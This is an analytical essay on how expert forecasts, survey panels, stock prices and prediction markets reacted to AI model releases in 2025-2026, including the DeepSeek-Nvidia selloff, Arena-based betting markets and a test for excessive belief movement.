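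Some forecasters pushed their dates back after finding mistakes in their own work. *AI 2027* had not accounted for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries, and correcting this moved its dates one to two years later. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 because of corrections to the forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he moved to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model. No single AI release caused either of these changes.

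Meanwhile, events were following the scenario quite closely. At the end of September 2025, when the mood was gloomy, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put real progress only about a month behind it, though the predictions due by then were the easiest to verify. But in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid self-improvement that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Moving their dates back by a year or two was therefore reasonable, but the evidence did not justify dismissing the scenario altogether.

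### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In August 2025 Greenblatt lengthened his timeline. At the start of the year he had thought models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August if companies greatly increased reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Time horizons were doubling faster than in 2024, but he suspected o3 had brought a one-time gain, and he expected a doubling about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, AI would need roughly 8.6 doublings, or about four years, to complete month-long tasks with 80% success.

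Time horizons would have to double every 96 days to get there by the start of 2028. Greenblatt also expected the full automation of research engineering to come more than a year after that point, and perhaps 3 to 18 months more to pass before AI could do all AI research. He cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, because a year of steady, fairly fast progress made the trend more likely to last.

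One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair objection to anyone who relied on GPT-5 alone, but Greenblatt relied on the whole year's trend, and he had said beforehand what he would expect to see if progress were going to be very fast. The router's failure on launch day played no part in his argument.

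He later moved to earlier dates. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, he put his median for full automation of AI research at about early 2031, sooner than his estimate at the start of 2025. After more thought, he moved to slightly later dates in the same thread and said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a fuller explanation, which concerns software tasks that are easy to check and need few original ideas. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of such tasks even when they would take people years or decades. At 90% reliability, he expected the limit to be more like hours or days.

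Greenblatt is among the most careful forecasters in this debate, and his median forecast still moved by about two years in eight months. Small changes in an assumed growth rate produce large changes in a predicted date several years away.

### What persuaded people in the winter of 2025–26

People changed their minds fastest when they used a model on their own work, and Karpathy is the best-known example. Wiblin also says useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. People who use a model on familiar work can judge its output well, but most of their experience is in programming, where a model can test its own code. They also tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

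Independent measurement mattered most to the AI Futures Project. METR had revised its method and its newer results continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

A rough calculation shows how much each change contributed. The longest time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. Reaching three working years of 2,000 hours each would take about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 more months. About three-quarters of the 24-month reduction therefore comes from measurements and a quarter from Kokotajlo's impression of one model. The Project's own forecasting model also allows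 the doublings to get faster, and Kokotajlo's published median moved by about 18 months.

Wiblin looked at the same chart but kept his forecast, because he had already expected time horizons to double every four months. A result should change a forecast only if it differs from what the forecaster expected, so two people can reasonably respond differently to the same chart.

By August the Project was also using uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version, which Lifland and colleagues explain, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

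months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 5 months, present uplift (U_now) at 2 and the target at 20, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Nobody knows present uplift well. METR's study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 on average in an internal survey. The formula gives about May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and about September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

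The AI Futures Project's third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo saw this as a reason for more confidence. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves, and the Project concedes that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

At the start of 2025, forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of the year. It reached about $30 billion. Their forecasts of benchmark scores were about right on average, so they had underestimated how much customers would pay for the abilities those benchmarks measure. By May 2026, Anthropic's rate alone was $47 billion.

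Revenue is harder to dismiss than enthusiasm because customers pay from their own budgets. It refutes the claim, common among critics in 2025, that AI is useless. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a company can earn a great deal from a tool that helps programmers and still be far from building one that replaces them.

Some experts saw AI produce a result in their own field. A Google engineer responsible for the Gemini API reported that Claude Code had taken an hour to reproduce a prototype of a system whose design her team had been exploring for a year. She was well placed to judge the result, but the year of exploration had probably taught her what to ask for, so comparing an hour with a year exaggerates the time saved.

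In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians were impressed, and they also explained why none of them had done it first. Most believed the conjecture and weren't trying to disprove it, the argument used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and the work was tedious. One mathematician had started on a similar approach and given up. Wiblin, who already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, thought the result was ambiguous evidence about AGI.

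### Evidence that pointed the other way

AI did much worse at running a business, and Wiblin called this perhaps his only major reason in 2026 to expect AGI later. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and made up a floor plan for an official application. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

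New human-run cafés often fail too, so the losses alone prove little. The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative. They could handle daily operations but did almost no long-term strategic planning, which is hard to train because its results take months to appear. A programmer using Claude Code would not notice this weakness, so people who use AI for programming and people who run such experiments can form very different views of the same generation of models.

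### Evidence and mood in each swing

The first swing, in early 2025, began with a real change, when reasoning models arrived and the Epoch Capabilities Index started to rise faster. But some of the excitement went beyond what forecasters believed. *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving about a year and a half before even its own writers expected one.

Experts pushed their dates back partly because they had learned that one hoped-for route to rapid progress would not work and that their forecasting models contained errors. Both were good reasons for moving the dates by a year or two. The shift also came from a false impression that GPT-5 proved progress had stopped, which was based mostly on the mood at the time.

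Opinion turned again in December because agents had become useful, which programmers could verify for themselves. But Wiblin's February postscript for 80,000 Hours warned that some of the new excitement was self-reinforcing. He thought the mood had been too calm in October and was probably too urgent in February. His own estimate moved about one year closer over the first half of 2026, which he considers fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. That is a substantial revision, but much smaller than the talk that winter would suggest.

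A smaller episode in the spring shows how easily people can mistake a jump for a trend. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Claude Mythos Preview brought roughly six months of progress in three months. At that pace, AGI would have arrived in half the expected time, but over the next two months progress returned to its old rate. Wiblin's preferred explanation is that Mythos was a much larger model, trained earlier than the usual schedule would suggest, though he notes that two data points can't prove it.

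### The new estimates of November 2026

Expert opinion moved sharply again in November 2026, in the same direction as the previous winter. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive August forecast had given so large an effect by then less than a 4% chance.

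All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At this third milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The authors' probabilities for AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

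Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the shift but thought many people were making updates they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working, and METR had largely confirmed it. Patel, whose interviews had shaped the discussion in autumn 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) endorsed METR's findings but argued that people were updating too quickly. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. It has no bearing on the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step, because it may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. People who doubted that AI research could be automated should therefore have changed their minds in November,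 but those with doubts about the rest of the economy had much less reason to.

### Why a panel moved less than the commentators

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

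Each panelist divides 100% among the levels, and the rating is the average level weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has a rating of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about nine months later, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who replied both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

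| Group | Mean rating, mid-2025 | Mean rating, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, which is a noticeable but not dramatic change. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the most common choice among superforecasters. The same people answered both times, so none of these changes came from a difference in who responded.

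Individual panelists' ratings changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of panelists raised their rating by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels, several times the average rise. Most of these changes cancelled out in the averages, but when a single commentator changes their mind, the public sees the whole change.

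The surveys were also badly timed to detect a reversal, because the first took place before most of the pessimism of autumn 2025 and the second after the recovery. If panelists became much more pessimistic in October and changed back by April, comparing the two surveys would show only the small difference between the end points. LEAP's figures are therefore good evidence of a modest rise over nine months, but they provide almost no evidence of how much panelists' views changed in between.

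A question about the world in 2040 is less sensitive to news than a question about whether agents are useful today. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, which he could have done without changing his view of the world in 2040, but anyone asked about today's agents has to change the answer as soon as they become useful.

Publicity adds to the contrast between Karpathy's reversal and the LEAP results. Journalists and podcasters quoted Karpathy because he had reversed his view, while programmers who felt much the same in December as in October had no change to announce. LEAP's results cover all respondents, including the 74% who stayed within one level of their earlier rating.

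Some of the panel's steadiness may also come from being slow to update. In the same spring survey, the Institute asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, and experts somewhat less.

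## How investors and prediction markets reacted to new models

Anyone can follow the judgments of investors and traders from minute to minute through prices. But a share price reflects investors' expectations of a company's future profits, so a new model moves it only if investors think the model will change those profits.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia, December 2024 to February 2025

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) dates to 27 December 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI data, had estimated about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, cites these figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He notes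 that most of the evidence for DeepSeek's low costs came from DeepSeek itself and that analysts later doubted it.

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

Nvidia's shares fell a week later, from $142.62 at the close on Friday 24 January to $118.51 at the close on Monday 27 January, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The fall of almost 17% wiped out about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. In response, Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement", as *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported.

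On Tuesday the shares rose 8.8%, recovering about 43% of the loss. Individual investors had bought at a record level during the fall, according to Vanda Research data cited by NBC Los Angeles. On 18 February the price passed $143 during trading, higher than just before the fall, according to The Japan Times (2025). Quartz put it at about $140 that day, with some 90% of the loss regained. The recovery therefore took about three weeks.

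### Whether attention or information moved the price

The share price held up for most of the week of R1's release and fell mainly between 24 and 27 January, which Taboga attributes to adoption data and outside analyses that had appeared in the meantime. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US store. The share price should have fallen in late December if investors had been reacting to the $5.576 million figure alone, or on 21 January, the first trading day after the release, if they had been reacting to R1's quality and price.

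The delay suggests that attention determined when investors sold. They could learn very little from the app's popularity about how many chips a good model needs, but they could infer that other shareholders were about to hear of DeepSeek and might sell. The partial rebound on Tuesday also fits this explanation. If Monday's fall had reflected a sound judgment, investors could hardly have learned enough overnight to reverse two-fifths of it.

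New information probably explains why share prices moved down and which companies were affected. In December, investors knew that DeepSeek said it had trained a good model cheaply. In January, they learned that DeepSeek had turned it into a reasoning model close to the best in the world, which they could check because the weights were public. Shares in companies that sell computing power fell most, while Meta, which buys a lot of it, rose 1.9%.

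A comparison with a later Chinese model supports this. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was also close to the best models of its time, but Moonshot AI charged about half as much as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller discount than R1's, and made no comparable claim about cheap training. Taboga compares the changes in share prices over the days when markets reacted to each model:

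| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (a rival Chinese lab) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount in both periods, but the heaviest losses fell on different companies. Before Kimi K3, Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring model with public weights, so it had the most to lose from a better one. Investors seem to have considered which companies each model would hurt. Taboga warns that both periods included company earnings reports, and that the July period also overlapped with renewed fighting between the US and Iran, so the table doesn't measure the effect of either model alone.

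R1's effect was unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* examined 29 releases by leading AI companies and found that shares with high exposure to AI did better than those with low exposure in the days around the releases. This pattern may not hold for models with public weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found signs that US technology shares do worse around releases of such models, though the estimates are imprecise.

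### Panic or a reasonable revaluation

The Japan Times called the episode "The Great DeepSeek Panic". A month later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that investors had got it wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's later results support him. The company took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. Cheaper models led people to use AI much more, and newer kinds of model used more computing power for each task.

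Despite that outcome, selling could have been reasonable in January 2025. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how much extra use lower costs would bring. If a task needs a tenth of the computing power, chip sales grow only if people do more than ten times as many tasks. Without knowing whether use would grow that much, an investor could have expected the companies buying Nvidia's chips to cut their spending.

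The size of the fall is harder to defend. If investors thought there was some chance that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, and otherwise expected no change, that chance would have had to rise from, say, 5% to about 38% for the price to fall 17%. If cheap training would have cut Nvidia's value by 80%, a rise from 5% to about 25% would have been enough. These are large changes to make in a week based on a cost figure that had been public for a month, but R1's quality was new, and a cautious investor could have made them.

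The recovery also doesn't show whether investors had panicked or had a reasonable fear. In the following weeks the big technology companies kept their spending plans, which was news about the demand for chips. Investors may have been responding to that news, or they may just have calmed down.

### The fall in software shares in early 2026

In January 2025 investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, and a year later that it would replace subscription business software. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026, and on 30 January added plug-ins for legal work, sales, marketing and other jobs.

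The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% on Tuesday 3 February and a further 0.73% on Wednesday, its sixth losing session in a row. By then the companies in the index had lost about $830 billion in value since 28 January, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% on the Tuesday, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

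Headlines blamed the plug-ins for the selloff, but they can't have started it, because two of the six losing sessions came before 30 January. The plug-ins confirmed a fear that many investors already had. Before the slide, The Decoder had reported that a group of software shares tracked by Morgan Stanley was down 15% for the year, after an 11% fall in 2025, and that Intuit, which makes tax software, had lost 16% in a week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, warned that the new Claude Opus 4.6 could make things worse.

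The index kept falling until April, when it was more than 26% below its late-January level. By October it had recovered that loss, which took a rise of about 35%. On 6 October, Jose (2026) reported in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that the index had reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year. The sector's expected earnings growth for 2026 had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

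Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the fall a "misguided panic". The higher earnings forecasts are good evidence that investors had expected the damage too soon, but weaker evidence that the fear was wrong, since a share's value depends on profits many years ahead. Jose quotes a strategist who thought the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

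The recovery was also uneven. By late November, Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% for the year and Intuit was down 58%, while the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89%. These figures come from هيربرت (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic by Al Bayan. In February investors had sold shares across the whole sector. By November they were separating the companies that AI might replace from those it might help, but their early negative judgment of Intuit had not changed.

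By then investors were selling chip shares. The S&P 500's chip companies, whose shares had soared earlier in the year, were slightly down for 2026, and so were its software companies. A strategist at Deutsche Bank said investors now saw chips as they had seen software six to nine months before. Investors were selling partly because the Democrats had won control of Congress in November and they feared a backlash against data centres. Software shares can therefore do better or worse than chip shares even when opinions of AI models have not changed.

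### How a market on the best model works

Prediction market prices reflect narrower judgments than share prices do. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Apart from the effects of fees and of tying up money, a price of 30 cents means traders as a group consider the event about 30% likely.

In August 2025 traders could bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. The contracts for the 12 companies had a total trading volume of $7.5 million. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company whose model scored highest on Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off, at noon Eastern time on 31 August. Ties would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Google would have won a tie with OpenAI.

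Style control is a correction that Arena can apply to its ratings. Voters tend to prefer answers that are longer and have more headings, lists and bold type. With style control on, the statistical model estimates how much these features help and removes their effect:

log-odds that A beats B = (rating of A − rating of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here γ measures how much voters like a given feature, such as length. With style control off, the last term disappears and its effect goes into the ratings. For example, model A might lead model B by 10 points if their answers had the same style, but B's longer answers might add 25 points to its rating. B would then lead by 15 points with style control off, and a contract on B's company would pay out.

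When GPT-5 launched on 7 August, traders' payout depended on whether it would lead the uncorrected ranking 24 days later, not on how good the model was. A trader who was 80% sure that GPT-5 was the best model for most people, but saw only a 15% chance that it would have the top uncorrected score, should have paid at most 15 cents for an OpenAI contract. The possibility that a rival would release a new model before the end of the month also reduced the contract's value.

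Three days after the launch, the technology analyst Ben Evans wrote that GPT-5 put OpenAI "back at the top of the benchmarks", though he saw no great leap in capability. On 31 August the market paid out on Google rather than OpenAI. Evans and the traders who bet on Google could both be right, because most benchmarks check answers against a key, while the market's outcome depended on what Arena's visitors preferred.

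Traders' estimates of OpenAI's chances changed a lot before the market closed. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists traders who had bought OpenAI contracts at average prices from about 16 cents to 52 cents. Another trader had paid an average of 97.8 cents to bet against OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI had about a 2% chance. These prices reflect how likely traders thought OpenAI was to top one leaderboard on one day, so treating them as a measure of GPT-5's reputation will overstate how much people's view of the model changed.

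The narrow rule lets traders and outsiders agree on who won. A market on which model is "really" best would need a judge, and traders would have to guess the judge's opinion. But the rule also rewards whatever raises an Arena score. A company could win with a model tuned to please voters, as Meta's experimental Llama 4 was, if Arena let the model into the ranking.

### A test for excessive movement

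A price that goes from 52 cents to 2 cents looks erratic, but large changes of opinion are sensible when the news is important. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a way to check whether forecasters move too much without knowing what news they received. It compares two quantities for a yes-or-no question, where p is the forecaster's probability of "yes":

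movement = sum of (new p − old p)² over all changes

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The reason is that a rational forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a known direction. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. For a single change, a little algebra gives:

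movement − uncertainty reduction = (2 × old p − 1) × (old p − new p)

The first bracketed term on the right is already fixed when the news arrives, and the second averages zero for a rational forecaster, so the difference averages zero too.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a forecaster estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. The forecaster starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

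A hypothetical forecaster gives a company a 60% chance of having the top model at the end of a month. The forecaster raises this to 80% after the company has a good launch, then cuts it to 25% after a rival's release. The company does not have the top model when the month ends.

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 |
| 0.80 to 0.25 | 0.3025 | 0.16 − 0.1875 = −0.0275 |
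| 0.25 to 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 − 0 = 0.1875 |
| Total | 0.405 | 0.24 |

The forecast moved about 1.7 times as much as the equation predicts on average. Most of the excess came from the fall from 80% to 25%, which left the forecaster slightly less certain than before.

This single path still proves nothing, because a perfectly rational forecaster could produce it. Suppose the first piece of news has a 75% chance of raising the probability from 60% to 80% and a 25% chance of ending the company's hopes. At 80%, there is a 4 in 15 chance of a rival's release that cuts the probability to 25%, and otherwise the company wins. At 25%, the company wins one time in four. All these probabilities are consistent with one another, and they produce four possible paths:

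| Path | How often it happens | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0 | 25% | 0.36 |
| 0.60, 0.80, 1 | 55% | 0.08 |
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.25, 0 | 15% | 0.405 |
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.25, 1 | 5% | 0.905 |

The average movement, weighted by how often each path occurs, is exactly 0.24. The rational forecaster moves less than this on most occasions and far more on a few. The path in the example occurs about one time in seven.

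A single series of forecasts can show irrationality on its own only if its swings are extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) above 2.69. Exceeding that would take eleven swings between 25% and 75%. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31, or six such swings.

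The test becomes much stronger with many questions. In the invented example, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction has a standard deviation of about 0.21. Detecting a forecaster who moves 20% too much, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 150 such questions (7.85 × 0.21² / 0.048²). The questions also have to be independent, so the 12 contracts in the August market don't count as 12 questions, because if Google wins, all the others lose.

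Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. In sports betting on the exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes. Removing these changes matters for markets on AI models too, because small movements add up. Each change between 40 and 41 cents adds only 0.0001 to the movement, but 10,000 of them add 1, which is four times the maximum average movement for a rational forecaster.

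The sports result gives some reason to trust a busy market more than an individual forecaster, though news from a match is clearer than news from an AI launch. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the same is true of AI, people will overreact to a launch-day demonstration and underreact to several months of consistent results.

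The test can't show whether Nvidia's fall and recovery were excessive, because it only works on quantities with fixed limits, such as probabilities, and a share price has no upper limit. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person's estimate can jump repeatedly from 0.01 to 0.99 and back if the true value could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. The same problem affects experts' median dates for AGI, since AGI could arrive next year or next century. The test would work on their published probabilities of AGI by a fixed year if enough forecasters kept updating them.

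## How well early verdicts predicted real effects

Forecasters can change their minds at a sensible rate and still be wrong, so their opinions also need to be compared with events. The comparison needs a claim that could fail, a date by which it should come true and a measure of the outcome. To test a vague verdict such as "GPT-5 is disappointing", someone has to turn it into a precise claim such as "No model will have a time horizon above four hours by February 2026". There is more than one way to do this, and the choice affects the result. For example, someone could score the excitement about DeepSeek R1 against Nvidia's sales, the number of people who use DeepSeek, or the prices of rival models.

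When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who answers 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Some questions are much easier than others, so a score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that the present trend will continue.

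### Seven verdicts on six releases

People who post about a new model rarely give a date or a probability. The table restates seven widely reported early verdicts as claims that could have proved false.

| Release | Early verdict | Outcome | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Investors: AI companies will need fewer chips | Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026 | Wrong |
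| Llama 4, April 2025 | Forum users: it is weaker than Meta's Arena rating implied | The downloadable version came 32nd on Arena; Meta had advertised second place | Right |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | ChatGPT users: the new product is worse than the old one | OpenAI admitted that the router had broken, and brought back GPT-4o | Right about launch week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Commentators: AI progress has stalled | The longest time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 12 by February 2026 | Wrong |
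| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Programmers: agents can finish substantial projects alone | Anthropic's annual revenue rate reached $47 billion by May 2026 | Right about programming, unclear about other work |
| Claude Cowork plug-ins, January 2026 | Investors: AI will replace much subscription software | Software shares regained their losses by October, but Intuit's did not | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Matt Shumer, an early tester: "essentially unusable" | It matched the best rival on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but complaints continued | Wrong about capability, too early to judge the product |

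The claim that progress had stalled is the easiest to test. At the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, the longest time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to a little over four hours by early February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, as about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Even the low end of that range is above the four hours or so expected from the old trend.

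The verdict on R1 is harder to score than it looks in the table. Investors may have meant that R1 would lead AI companies to buy fewer chips, and nobody can observe how many they would have bought without it.

The verdicts that held up best came from people describing software they had used. The two that failed outright treated one release as evidence about the whole chip market or the whole field. However, some of the successful verdicts were closer to reports than to predictions, such as the August 2025 complaints from ChatGPT users about a router that had already broken.

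Seven verdicts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they are not a random sample. Reporters and researchers kept repeating them, often because they later looked very wise or very foolish. A forum thread with hundreds of comments usually contains opposite opinions, and anyone who picks out the leading one today already knows which side was right.

### Karpathy's grading of Hacker News

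In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried to score forum opinions on a larger scale, using Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders. He describes the project in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. His program downloaded the 30 front-page articles and their comments for each day of December 2015 and sent all 930 threads to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. He told the model to look up what had happened since, choose the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and grade individual commenters from A+ to F. The run cost about $58 and took roughly an hour.

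Karpathy then ranked the commenters by average grade in a *Hall of Fame*. The top-ranked user averaged 3.83, or A−, across 25 grades. Many of that user's best grades were for comments about programming languages and browser security, including a prediction that several specialised languages would coexist.

The results are on the website *HN Time Capsule*, whose page for 11 December 2015 lists the thread in which Hacker News users learned that OpenAI had been founded. The announcement received 376 comments and 1,107 upvotes, more than three times the upvotes of any other story that day. GPT-5.1 gave the thread 10 out of 10 for how interesting it was in hindsight. OpenAI makes GPT-5.1, but few people would dispute the score.

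The score measures interest, so it doesn't show that any commenter foresaw what OpenAI would become. The votes show that readers immediately recognised an important announcement, but votes were a poor guide to other stories on the same page. A joke site that ran a pyramid scheme in start-up stickers came third that day with 332 points, and GPT-5.1 gave it 5 for interest. A story about US states classing Uber drivers as contractors got 95 points, and GPT-5.1 gave it 9.

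The grades are weak evidence of foresight, mainly because GPT-5.1 had information about the outcomes when it graded the comments. If a commenter mentions two possibilities, a grader with hindsight will tend to notice the one that came true. A fairer method would be to write down each comment's claims, with dates and outcome measures, before anyone looked up the results.

GPT-5.1 also graded comments that made no prediction. One user got a B+ for recommending a novel about Alzheimer's disease, and another got a C for submitting an article without taking a position on it. In the Hacker News discussion of the project, kbenson, one of the graded users, wrote that they had deliberately avoided making predictions over the years. Another, tptacek, found that one of his A+ grades was for a thread in which he had written roughly one sentence.

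The grades also lack a baseline, which matters even more. One commenter noticed that "boring" claims seemed to age best. Another replied that anyone can predict the sun will rise tomorrow and shouldn't get high marks for it. Comparing each forecast with what most people believed at the time would solve this. If most people give an event a 90% chance, one user says 95%, and it happens, the user's Brier score is better than the majority's by 0.0075 (0.01 − 0.0025). If most people give another event a 10% chance, a user says 40%, and it happens, the improvement is 0.45 (0.81 − 0.36), or 60 times as large. On Karpathy's scale, the first user could easily get the higher grade for sounding more certain of something true.

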